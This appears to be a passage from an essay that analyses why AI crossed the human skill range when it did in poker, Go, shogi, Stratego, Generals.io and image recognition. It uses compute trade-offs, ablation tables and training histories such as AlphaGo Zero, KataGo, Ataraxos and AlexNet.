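Search was worth more in poker than in Hex, but it first needed a new method. Poker players cannot see each other's cards, so the best move may depend on what the opponent could have won by acting differently earlier. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates this with a coin toss. One player sees how the coin landed and can either sell it, gaining 50 cents for heads and losing 50 cents for tails, or make the other player guess the result for a dollar. The guesser should say heads a quarter of the time. If the two sale values are swapped, the guesser should say heads three-quarters of the time. The guessing game is the same in both cases, so a search that looks only at that game cannot find the right frequency.

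Poker programs therefore relied mainly on a strategy computed in advance for a simplified game, in which all the hands in a "bucket" of similar hands are played the same way. Brown and Sandholm measured how much a perfect opponent could win against such a strategy in a cut-down version of Texas hold'em. With 200 buckets, the opponent could win 685 thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet) per hand. Using a hundred times as many buckets reduced this to 346, while adding their new search method to the 200-bucket strategy reduced it to 113.

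If every hundredfold increase in buckets kept halving the losses, matching the search would take about 180,000 times as many buckets. The true factor is probably lower, because with about 276,000 times as many, every distinct situation would have its own bucket and these losses would disappear. Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, based on an interview with Brown, equates test-time compute with a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in model size. These figures are far above the 34 to 200 times for Hex, but the comparison is rough because they measure buckets or model size, not training compute.

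The results against professionals are consistent with this. In 2015 the program Claudico lost to four of them by 9.1 big blinds per hundred hands over 80,000 hands (Brown 2026, *RL for LLMs*). In 2017 its successor Libratus, which used the new search, became the first program to beat top players at two-player no-limit hold'em. Other things may have changed between the two matches, so they cannot isolate the effect of search, but the tests on the cut-down game suggest that the effect was large.

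### Reasoning models

The search methods for Go and poker each suited one kind of game. In Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), Brown said that a truly general way to use extra compute at test time would "unlock a lot of potential". One simple way is to ask a language model the same question many times and take the most common answer. This raised the model Minerva's score on a mathematics test from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the gains stopped before 100 attempts.

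In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. Such models train on problems with checkable answers and learn to work through a question at length before replying. According to Brown, o1 worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and OpenAI's model for the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours. By 2026, systems built around reasoning models were running for days or weeks.

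The exchange rate between training and test-time compute is similar in language models and Hex. Villalobos and Atkinson surveyed several ways of making this trade in 2023, and Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique can save about a factor of ten. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* draws on their survey and Jones to estimate that ten times more test-time compute often helps as much as 3 to 10 times more pretraining.

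*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) made the comparison for recent models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens (pieces of text) to reach a score of 70%, while the others needed 111,300. The paper reports this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but the two counts are only 14-fold apart, which is almost exactly Jones's figure. Some of that agreement must be luck, because the models differed in age and design as well as in training compute, and a smaller model usually needs less compute to produce a token.

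More thinking does not fully make up for less training. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores level off as the number of tokens grows, and models with more training compute do better at any given number of tokens. The benefit of extra tokens also depends on the task. OpenAI released two models on the same day, one with nine times more training compute than the other. The larger model gained about five times as much per extra token on a test of scientific programming, but less than the smaller one on another benchmark. According to Latent Space, reasoning of this kind became possible only after GPT-4, so a model apparently has to be fairly capable before extra thinking helps.

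Test-time compute can substitute for training, so when AI crosses the human range depends partly on how much someone will pay for each game or answer. For example, Deep Blue had a nine-year lead over desktop programs. Brown expects such leads to be much shorter now and suggests that a capability costing $1 million today might cost $100 a year later.

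## Go: self-play, human games and a large team

In 2015 the best commercial Go programs were still strong amateurs. In January 2017 AlphaGo Master, from Google's AI company DeepMind, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. That May AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, so Grace dates the end of the crossing to 2017. In the preceding decade, Go programs had gained a new search method, deep neural networks, self-play on a huge scale and a corporate budget. Programmers have since removed or replaced several of these ingredients one at a time, so the evidence about causes is better for Go than for chess.

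### A stone a year

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. The weaker player may start with extra stones on the board, called handicap stones. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu, for a beginner, to 1 kyu and then from 1 dan to about 7 dan, with each rank worth roughly one handicap stone. Professionals have a separate dan scale.

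Grace found that programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Part of the evidence comes from the Ing Cup, which until 2000 offered prizes to programs that could beat strong teenage players with ever smaller handicaps. Progress was uneven. The winning handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year, but it also went three years without changing. The program Zen gained close to one dan a year on the KGS Go server between 2009 and 2013.

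The average includes a period of very slow progress. In 1997 the leading program, Handtalk, beat two of three Taiwanese trainee professionals with an 11-stone handicap, which computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* converts to about 6 kyu. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives a server rank of 5 kyu for GNU Go, which used the best search methods from before 2006. The 1997 result may overstate Handtalk's strength, because people who knew a program's weaknesses could beat it at much larger handicaps than other players could. Still, computer-go.info reports that from about 2000 to 2006 faster processors did little for Go programs, while chess programs used them to search deeper.

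Chess-style search needs a quick way to judge the positions where it stops, and nobody could write a good one for Go. Searching to the end of the game is impractical because a typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, judges a position by playing many quick games from it. From the current position, the program follows the moves that have scored best so far, with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. When it reaches a position outside its tree, it adds that position, plays partly random moves to the end of the game and records the winner. It then updates the average result of every move along the path. After thousands of repetitions, it plays the move it has tried most often.

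With this method, extra compute again made programs stronger, because more simulated games give better estimates. Gelly and Silver's program MoGo was the first to reach dan level on a small 9×9 board, as they describe in *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go* (2011). According to *Computer Go*, programs first held low dan ranks on the full board in 2009, and Zen reached 5 dan in 2011 on a 26-core machine. By 2015 Zen and its rival Crazy Stone were both ranked 6 dan.

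Programs therefore climbed about ten ranks in the nine years after 2006, but only about one of those after 2011. This is weak evidence of a slowdown because the machines and time limits differed, but it fits Grace's finding that each doubling of compute added around 100 Elo points in the middle of the range and fewer at higher levels. The change in method may also explain part of the wide scatter in the regression of Go strength on compute, since programs after 2006 played much better on the same machine than earlier ones did.

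### What AlphaGo added

The first AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks. The policy network identifies promising moves, so the search can skip most of the others. The value network estimates who will win from a given position.

DeepMind trained the policy network to predict the moves in 160,000 games by strong amateurs on KGS. It predicted 57% of the moves correctly, compared with 44% for the best earlier network from another group. A copy of this network then improved by playing earlier versions of itself. Finally, DeepMind trained the value network to predict the winners of games that the improved copy played against itself.

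Silver and colleagues ran a tournament between complete and reduced versions of AlphaGo on a single machine.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 2890 |
| Without the value network | 2416 |
| Without the quick simulated games | 2177 |
| Without the policy network | 2077 |
| Policy network alone, without search | 1517 |
| Crazy Stone, the strongest earlier program tested | 1929 |

The version without the value network had learned only from human games but was 487 points stronger than Crazy Stone. Adding the value network, the only part that depended on self-play, brought another 474 points. Deep networks trained on human games account for about half of AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs, and self-play for the other half. This split is approximate because it depends on the order in which the parts are added, and because AlphaGo's machine had eight GPUs while Crazy Stone's had none.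 The version without the value network would still have been unlikely to beat a professional. It was 492 points below Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo beat 5–0 in October 2015, so its expected score against him was about 6%.

DeepMind first tried to train the value network on human games as well. These contained 29 million positions but only 160,000 results, because all the positions in a game share one winner. The network memorised these results, so its error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on but 0.37 on new games. DeepMind then generated 30 million games by self-play and took one position from each, which brought the errors to 0.226 on training games and 0.234 on new ones. At this stage, DeepMind used self-play mainly to produce more data than people had recorded.

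Human games remained the better source for suggesting moves. AlphaGo's search worked better with the policy network trained only on human moves, even though the network improved by self-play won over 80% of the direct games between the two. Silver and colleagues suspect that people choose a more varied range of promising moves, whereas self-play training concentrates on a single best move.

Using more hardware during play mattered less. With a single GPU, AlphaGo was still rated 2181, which was 252 points above Crazy Stone. Going from eight GPUs to 176, with 25 times as many CPUs, added 250 points. These tests do not cover training, which took about a month on 50 GPUs and would have taken about four years on one.

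### The self-play loop

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, used no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started with a network whose weights were random and repeated the following steps:

1. The network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move and a forecast of the winner.
2. A tree search uses these outputs to explore 1,600 continuations. It usually finds better moves than the network's first suggestions.
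3. The program plays both sides of a game in this way until the end, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to those from the search and its forecasts come closer to the actual results.
5. The new network takes over if it wins more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best one.

The fourth step minimises (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty for large weights. Here z is the actual result (+1 or −1), v is the forecast, and π and p are the probabilities that the search and the network give to each move. The first term penalises wrong forecasts, and the second penalises the network for giving low probability to moves that the search gives high probability.

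The loop can continue for as long as search improves on the network's own play. Even at the end of training, the network rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it, so the network could still have learned much from the search. The results of finished games keep the training aimed at winning. Without them, the network and the search could reinforce each other's errors.

The rules of Go are a perfect simulator for this loop. The program uses them to generate positions during the search, play the training games and decide the winner. Small errors in a simulator could do great damage, because the search would tend to find and exploit any move that wins only because of an error. The simulator also needs little compute, so AlphaGo Zero could play 4.9 million games in its first three-day run.

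Even in Go, determining a clear winner took some care. People usually stop playing when both sides agree on which stones are dead, and the usual scoring rules don't clearly define the result if a game stops before the borders are settled. DeepMind therefore trained with rules that can score any final position mechanically, and capped games at 722 moves.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the leading professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100–0. To test the value of human games, DeepMind trained an identical network to imitate the KGS players. Training it to predict moves and winners together, with little weight on the winners, avoided the memorising that had spoiled the earlier attempt with human games. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero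 could beat it within a day of training.

That comparison shows that the loop is better than imitation, but not that human games are a handicap, because AlphaGo Zero learned from about thirty times as many games and from search results for every position. AlphaGo Master used the same loop but started from human games, and it was already stronger than any professional. It later lost 89–11 to a larger AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 40 days. DeepMind did not report a match between two programs that differed only in whether they started from human games, so the effect of starting from them is unknown.

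Network design also mattered. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same self-play games and combined each with the same search. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's network design with a residual network, which other researchers had developed for image recognition, added over 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks into one added around 600 more.

### Why backgammon fell first

Self-play was an old idea by then. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon reached expert level in backgammon by playing against itself. After each move, it adjusted its estimate of the previous position towards its estimate of the new one, a method called temporal-difference learning. The Go programs NeuroGo and RLGO later used the same kind of learning but reached only a weak amateur level. Self-play alone therefore cannot explain why AI crossed the human range in Go when it did.

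Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair argued that much of TD-Gammon's success came from features of backgammon itself. They replaced temporal-difference learning with a much cruder method, making random changes to a network and moving it towards the changed version when that version won. This produced a competent player. Backgammon's dice lead games into varied positions, so a program explores the game without having to try unusual moves. The dice also let a slightly better or worse player win some of the time, which gives a learner a gradual signal. Pollack and Blair's program was much weaker than TD-Gammon, so the learning method mattered as well.

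Go has no dice, so AlphaGo Zero needed an artificial source of randomness. It added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search and chose the first 30 moves of each training game partly at random. Misreading a single sequence of moves also hurts a player far more reliably in Go than in backgammon, which is probably why search during training made such a difference.

### What self-play cost

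Each new version of AlphaGo either needed less hardware to play or was much stronger on the same hardware. TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.

| Version | Date | Hardware during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5185 |

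AlphaGo Zero took about 0.4 seconds per move in its self-play training games. If a game lasted about 200 moves, one machine would have needed about 12 years to play the 4.9 million games of the first run. That run took three days, so DeepMind must have used something like 1,500 machines at once. The short training time reflects DeepMind's budget as much as the method's efficiency. The 40-day run produced 29 million games with a network twice as deep.

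Much of this computation was unnecessary. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, a program that also started from random play and used no human games. Its main run took 19 days on about 27 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of DeepMind's method, had used about 74 GPU-years and was slightly weaker. AlphaZero had used about 41 TPU-years for Go.

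Wu measured where the roughly 50-fold saving came from by leaving out one component at a time in two-day training runs. The last column shows how many times faster the full version reached the same rating.

| Component removed | Elo points lost | Speed-up it had provided |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing quick and thorough searches | 87 | 1.37 |
| Forced trials of unusual moves, with the bad ones removed from the training data | 53 | 1.25 |
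| Network layers that summarise the whole board | 176 | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 74 | 1.30 |
| Predicting the score and the owner of each point | 190 | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 161 | 1.55 |

KataGo's most valuable component let the network learn more from each game. Normally, the only feedback from a finished game is who won. KataGo also learned to predict which player would own each point on the board, so if it misjudged one corner, it got feedback about that corner. It also searched thoroughly on only a quarter of its turns and played the others quickly, which produced more finished games, and so more results to learn from, for the same compute.

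The six factors multiply to 9.1, well short of 50. Wu suspects that the short runs understate the gains, since several components helped more as training went on, and attributes some of the remaining gap to differences in engineering. Components can also overlap, as they did in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, so the product could instead be too high. Either way, no single technique explains KataGo's efficiency. The two Go-specific rows together give a factor of 2.6 and the general improvements give 3.6, so knowledge of the game still helped, even though the method was designed to work without it.

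Others used the compute they saved to train stronger programs. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo's later networks took over 15,000 GPU-days to train, compared with 513 for the original. The paper also reports that opponents trained specifically to exploit KataGo's mistakes beat it. A program can play far above the human range in ordinary games and still have weaknesses that such opponents can find.

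### Money, rivals and the date without DeepMind

Most Go programs before AlphaGo came from individuals, pairs of programmers or university groups. The first AlphaGo paper had 20 authors. According to a University of Alberta timeline, Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported price of over $500 million. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui the following year, and this timing fits the attention explanation well.

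But growing numbers of programmers had already been working on Go full time since about 1990, according to computer-go.info. A rich sponsor also does not guarantee a quick result. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* reports that IBM employed a dedicated team for more than a decade to build Deep Blue. DeepMind's team had better methods available, including tree search that could use more compute and deep networks that had already succeeded with images.

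Other groups were working with these methods. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh independently trained a network to predict expert moves in late 2014, at about the same time as DeepMind's first attempt. Without search, their network won 12% of its games against the tree-search program Fuego. Facebook built a program called Darkforest, and the Japanese company Dwango supported a new version of Zen. None of them had matched AlphaGo by the time AlphaGo beat Fan Hui.

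After DeepMind published its method, others reproduced it. *Learning to Play* (2026) lists versions from Facebook and Tencent, as well as Leela, which was trained on compute contributed by volunteers. A single programmer with fewer than 30 GPUs then built KataGo, which surpassed some of these efforts. But all these developers already knew that the method worked, which DeepMind had to find out for itself.

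Silver and colleagues wrote that people had believed a victory over a professional was "at least a decade away". They cite three works for this claim, published in 2000, 2002 and 2014. The forecasts from 2000 and 2002 could have been right, since AlphaGo won more than a decade later.

Extrapolating the old trend gives very different dates depending on the measure. By computer-go.info's conversion, a top professional is about three stones stronger than a 6-dan amateur, so programs improving by a stone a year would have caught up in 2018. That is probably too early. In DeepMind's tournament, a four-stone handicap raised Crazy Stone's rating by 597 points, or about 150 per stone. By that measure, even Fan Hui was between six and seven stones ahead of Crazy Stone, and programs improving by a stone a year would have reached his level in about 2022. At the 84 Elo points a year that Thompson and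 colleagues found for Go programs, they would have reached it in about 2027.

The later dates assume that nobody else would have made good use of deep networks. The version of AlphaGo without self-play equalled nearly six years of progress at the old rate, and it relied on move prediction and tree search, which several rivals were trying to combine. Those rivals would still have needed to train a good value network, but they had public records of human games, and their compute was getting cheaper. A delay of a few years therefore seems more likely than a decade. The large team and budget probably determined who crossed the professional level first and made it happen sooner, while the methods of 2006 and 2014 made a rapid crossing possible.

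## Stratego and Generals.io: late games beaten cheaply by general methods

AlphaGo Zero's self-play loop used little knowledge of Go beyond the rules, so DeepMind could try it on other games with few changes. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied it to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game but kept the same network design and almost the same settings. The main changes allowed for draws and removed tricks that relied on the symmetry of the Go board.

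### Shogi before and after AlphaZero

*Contemporary Computer Shogi (May 2024)* (Takizawa, 2024) dates the first shogi program to late 1974. Shogi is harder to search than chess because captured pieces change sides and can return almost anywhere on the board. Programs were still weak amateurs in the 1980s and first beat leading amateurs in 2008. In March 2013, Ponanza became the first program to publicly beat an active professional, according to The Japan Times' *computer beats active shogi pro for first time* (2013). By 2017 the best programs had also beaten human champions, so crossing the human skill range took about 43 years, close to the 49 for chess.

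These programs used the same kind of search as chess programs, and by the end they no longer needed unusual hardware. In the 2013 series, five programs, one of them running on 667 processors, won three games against professionals, drew one and lost one. In 2014 the organisers limited each program to a single six-core processor and let the professionals practise against it beforehand, yet the programs won four games out of five. Ponanza won in both years, although its search speed fell from 30 million positions a second to 3 million. Ten games are weak evidence, but they suggest the software was improving quickly.

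AlphaZero overtook Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, after less than two hours of training, and Stockfish after four. In 100-game matches, it then beat Elmo with 90 wins, 8 losses and 2 draws, and Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws. It searched about a thousandth as many positions per second as its opponents, but the comparison isn't fair because AlphaZero played on four TPUs and the other programs used ordinary processors.

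As with AlphaGo Zero, the short training times depended on running many machines at once, here 5,000 TPUs. Older programs had already taken AI across the human range in both games. AlphaZero showed that a general method could replace decades of specialised work within a day, though in shogi the replacement was incomplete. Takizawa reports that the winner of the 2024 computer shogi championship used a small neural network designed for quick updating, which suits a traditional search, and finished ahead of the deep-learning program that had won the two previous years.

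### Why Stratego resisted

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. Players can see where enemy pieces stand but learn what a piece is only when it fights. Each side has more than 10³³ possible arrangements.

Chess and Go programs search from a known position, but Stratego players can't see which pieces their opponent has where. The search methods that succeeded in poker handle hidden cards by considering every hand the opponent could hold. Texas hold'em has 1,326 such hands, whereas a Stratego opponent can arrange their pieces in about 10³³ ways, too many to list.

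Hidden information also disrupts self-play. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If the first player favours heads, the second learns to show tails. The first then switches to tails, and the second switches to heads. Each change improves a player's results against the current opponent, but neither player becomes harder to beat. If both choose at random with equal odds, they reach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing alone. Stratego players similarly have to vary their arrangements and bluffs, and a program that learns only to beat its latest version can keep cycling through the same strategies.

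### DeepNash

DeepMind's answer was DeepNash, described by Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. It used no search. To stop the cycling, they changed the reward for each move to

reward − η log(π / π_ref)

where π is the probability the player gave to the move, π_ref is its probability under a reference strategy, and η sets the strength of the pull towards that reference. The opponent's penalty is added to the player's reward, so one side's gain is still the other's loss. With this pull, learning settles at a single point instead of circling. That point is not yet the equilibrium of the real game, so it becomes the new reference and the process starts again.

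In matching pennies, Perolat and colleagues started from a reference strategy that chose heads 99.9% of the time. The first round settled at 90% heads for one player and 26% for the other. Solving the same equations again gives about 47% and 39% after the second round, and 48% and 50% after the third.

Earlier Stratego programs had played only at amateur level. DeepNash played eight of them and won at least 97% of its games against each. In April 2022 it also won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon, which put it third in the site's rankings.

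In the comments on sanxiyn's *DeepMind on Stratego, an imperfect information game* (2022), one reader asked why the AI had stopped near human level. Christiano replied that hidden information might limit how often anyone can win, and guessed that a strong player taking risks could beat even a perfect player 10 to 20% of the time.

Later evidence suggests that DeepNash was weaker than the best human players. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that most strong players had left Gravon by 2022. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced. Sokota and colleagues built a rival program, so they had a reason to stress DeepNash's weaknesses, but the championship results support their criticism.

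### Ataraxos

That rival program is Ataraxos, which six university researchers first presented in November 2025. It played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew it would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and keep exploiting it. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games.

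Like DeepNash, Ataraxos learned through self-play with regularisation, which pulls the program towards a reference strategy. Its reference for moves was always random play, which chooses any movable piece and then any legal move for it. The central idea was to match the strength of the pull to the size of each training update. Early in training, a strong pull kept large updates from setting off cycles. Later, the researchers weakened the pull so that play could become more precise, and made the updates smaller to keep learning stable. When they weakened the pull too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then lost the variety in its play, which left it easy to exploit and with little capacity to learn more.

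To search, Ataraxos needs some idea of the opponent's pieces. A second network, the belief network, learned to guess them from self-play games, where the true answers are on record. Before each move, the program takes these steps:

1. It draws possible arrangements of the hidden pieces from the belief network.
2. It tries each candidate move in these arrangements and plays on for up to 40 moves, choosing for both sides with its own move network.
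3. It averages the results that the network predicts for the positions it reaches.
4. It treats these averages as if they came from training and makes one more update, which applies only to the current decision.

The last step avoids working out a strategy for every possible arrangement. Sokota and colleagues measured what the parts of the search contributed.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2095 |
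| Full search | 2218 |
| Search with a belief based on random play | 2148 |
| Search with no pull towards the network's own choices | 1733 |

The search added 123 Elo points, and more than half of that gain depended on the learned beliefs. Without the pull, the search made play much worse, because it exploited quirks of its own network that other opponents did not share. The full search took about 300 times as long per move as the network alone, so it gained about 50 points per tenfold increase in compute, compared with more than 200 in the chess programs AlphaZero and Leela. Elo ratings can understate differences in Stratego, but most of Ataraxos's strength clearly came from training.

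### Where the savings came from

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Training hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for 2 to 3 months | 16 GPUs for a week, plus 4 for four days |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | under $8,000 |
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | about 160 million |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | about 50 billion |

Sokota and colleagues estimated the cost of training DeepNash, partly from the recollection of one of its developers. Ataraxos cost roughly 500 times less to train and used at least 100 times fewer training examples, so cheaper processing of each example accounts for a factor of only about five. Most of the saving came from needing fewer examples, which points to better algorithms more than to faster machines or a faster simulator.

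One technique reduced the number of examples by training only on moves that turned out much better or worse than expected. This made each round of training about 2.5 times faster, and the program also learned more from each game.

The simulator still mattered. Sokota and colleagues wrote one that runs on a GPU and aimed for about 10 million board updates a second. At that speed, one copy of it could have produced all 208 billion moves of the training run in about six hours. The run took a week, so most of the time must have gone into running and training the networks, and an even faster simulator would have helped little.

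The MIT news office's *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026) reports that Ataraxos outperformed more expensive models. The comparison with DeepNash is indirect because the two never played each other. DeepMind told the Ataraxos team that DeepNash's code no longer works. Both programs did play Niemeijer, who beat DeepNash in 2023.

The method also worked in other games. In Barrage Stratego, which has eight pieces a side, Ataraxos beat three world champions in series of 50 games. The closest series was against Niemeijer, whom it beat 26 to 21 without search and then 31 to 14 in a second series with search. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, it set records for two to five players. It also beat the best earlier programs at dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third, but it did not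 play humans in that game.

### Generals.io and the speed of practice

Generals.io is an online war game in which players expand their territory across a grid and try to capture the enemy general. Most of the board is hidden, and both players move every half second. For years the strongest program was Human.exe, which a hobbyist wrote by hand. It checks about thirty plans in a fixed order and plays the first that applies.

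Matej Straka's first learning program, built for a master's thesis, narrowly surpassed it, winning 54.8% of their games. In *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (Straka, 2026), he attributes the narrow margin to a slow simulator. A program that moves at random almost never captures the enemy general, so it rarely gets a useful reward. Straka therefore started training with 16,320 human games and added rewards for gaining land and armies. He also trained the program against a pool of its earlier versions to prevent cycling.

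The second program used none of the three. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes its training, which took seven days on four GPUs. The program played only against its current self and was rewarded only for winning. It came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month test. It beat Mithraaaa, whom the community considers the best player ever, by 189 games to 67, and shimatetsu, who shared the highest human rating in that period, by 32 to 18.

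On the same processor, the new simulator ran 684,000 turns a second, about 78 times as many as the old one's 8,800. Moving it to a GPU made it another 63 times faster. To check its accuracy, Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 real games and found that every square matched on every turn.

Training sped up less than these figures suggest. Straka puts the second program's overall throughput at about 100 times the first's. At the first program's rate, the seven-day run would have taken almost two years.

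That is good evidence that simulator speed was a cause, but other things changed too. The new program used a transformer, the type of network behind language models, adapted from Ataraxos, and a borrowed method of training only on the most informative moves. It still needed help to get started, so the researchers first placed the two generals a few squares apart, where even random play sometimes won, and then gradually increased the distance.

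In a smaller experiment, extra rewards for land and armies still added 150 Elo points after 24 hours of training and 90 after 48. As Straka argues, such rewards seem to matter less with more experience, although the experiment ended before the advantage disappeared.

### Neglect or difficulty

Neglect is a good explanation for why AI took so long to reach the top in Generals.io. The basic learning method, a standard form of reinforcement learning called PPO, dates from 2017. Two earlier research programs were far weaker than Human.exe, and nobody had built a simulator fast enough for large-scale training. One student's project then went from the top 25 to first place in about a year. At the hourly price implied by Ataraxos's bill, the final training run would have cost about $2,000.

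The human standard in Generals.io was probably also lower than in chess, since the game has only a few thousand active players and no long professional tradition. A commenter on sanxiyn's post similarly argued that top Stratego players are far below what people could achieve.

In Stratego, neglect explains only part of the delay. Before 2022, Stratego programs came from a small computer championship and a student contest, so their amateur level may reflect how few people had tried. But DeepMind then used millions of dollars' worth of compute and still fell short of the best players. Progress required a better training method, which Ataraxos supplied at a tiny fraction of the cost. That cost excludes the years of theory behind the method, the failed experiments, and the development of the GPUs it ran on. The same training run would have cost far more on 2012 hardware.

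The team and free-for-all versions of Generals.io, which AI had not mastered by 2026, offer a further check. The new simulator already runs both at 18.6 million turns a second on one GPU, but Straka and colleagues left training for them to future work. If neglect is the only obstacle, a small research group should be able to master them soon. The free-for-all version may be harder because, with three or more players, an equilibrium strategy doesn't protect a player from opponents who join forces. The results in Hanabi and dou dizhu suggest that current methods can handle partners, so AI will probably master the team version first.

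## Image recognition: labelled data, graphics chips and a yearly contest

Game-playing programs can make their own training data, because the rules determine who won. A program that learns to recognise objects in photographs usually needs people to label the photographs. Until 2009 people had done this only on a small scale. Caltech 101, one of the first standard collections, typically offered 15 to 30 training pictures for each of its 101 kinds of object. PASCAL VOC, a yearly contest that began in 2005, had 19,737 pictures in 20 categories by 2010.

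### A million labelled pictures

Researchers at Stanford and Princeton released ImageNet in 2009. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how they took its categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They searched the web for pictures of each category using its synonyms, then found more by translating the search terms into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

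They then paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to confirm what each picture showed. Several people voted on each one, and hard categories needed more votes, since fewer people can recognise a Burmese cat than a cat. In a check of 80 categories, 99.7% of the labels were right. By August 2014 ImageNet had 14.2 million pictures in 21,841 categories.

The yearly ImageNet contest, which started in 2010, used about 1.2 million of these pictures in 1,000 categories for training. Entrants then labelled at least 100,000 new pictures without seeing the answers. The error rates up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the last rate comes from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

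| Year | Winner | Error with five guesses | Cut from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6% | 46% |

The 2012 result looks more like the start of a faster trend than a single jump, because the winners of 2014 and 2015 cut the error by a larger proportion than AlexNet did in 2012. The evidence for a slower trend before 2012 is weak, since it covers only one year and the organisers changed some categories in both 2011 and 2012. The blogger srconstantin instead describes progress from 2010 to 2016 as roughly steady on a logarithmic scale, apart from one jump in 2012.

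### What AlexNet changed

The winning programs of 2010 and 2011 described small patches of a picture with fixed formulas that people had designed, then combined the descriptions into a long list of numbers. They learned only the last step, which turned the list into a category. Three people at the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, which learned every step from the pixels onwards. It was a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole picture, and it had 60 million weights.

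All the teams in the 2012 contest could train on the same pictures. AlexNet had an error rate of 16.4%, and the best other team had 26.2%. A second AlexNet entry, which trained on additional ImageNet pictures, reached 15.3%. The new method and the compute it used therefore lowered the error rate by almost ten percentage points, and the extra pictures lowered it by about one more. But AlexNet would probably have done worse with far fewer than a million pictures, because a network with so many weights can easily memorise a small collection.

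Convolutional networks were thirty years old by then. Researchers described them in 1982 and in 1989 combined them with backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each weight should change to reduce the network's errors. By 1998, according to srconstantin, such networks misread fewer than 1% of handwritten digits, a task with small pictures and ten possible answers.

The networks of 1989 also lacked some useful techniques. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) describes how the researcher Andrej Karpathy added modern techniques to a network from that year and cut its error by more than half without extra compute or data. One was dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it memorises less. AlexNet also used dropout, which was new in 2012. Part of the delay was therefore due to missing methods, even though the basic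 design was old.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Neural networks are the essay's main example of an idea that lost this way for decades. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and most of these multiplications do not depend on each other. An ordinary processor (CPU) works through instructions largely in sequence and fetches its data through a single channel, so it spends much of its time waiting for data.

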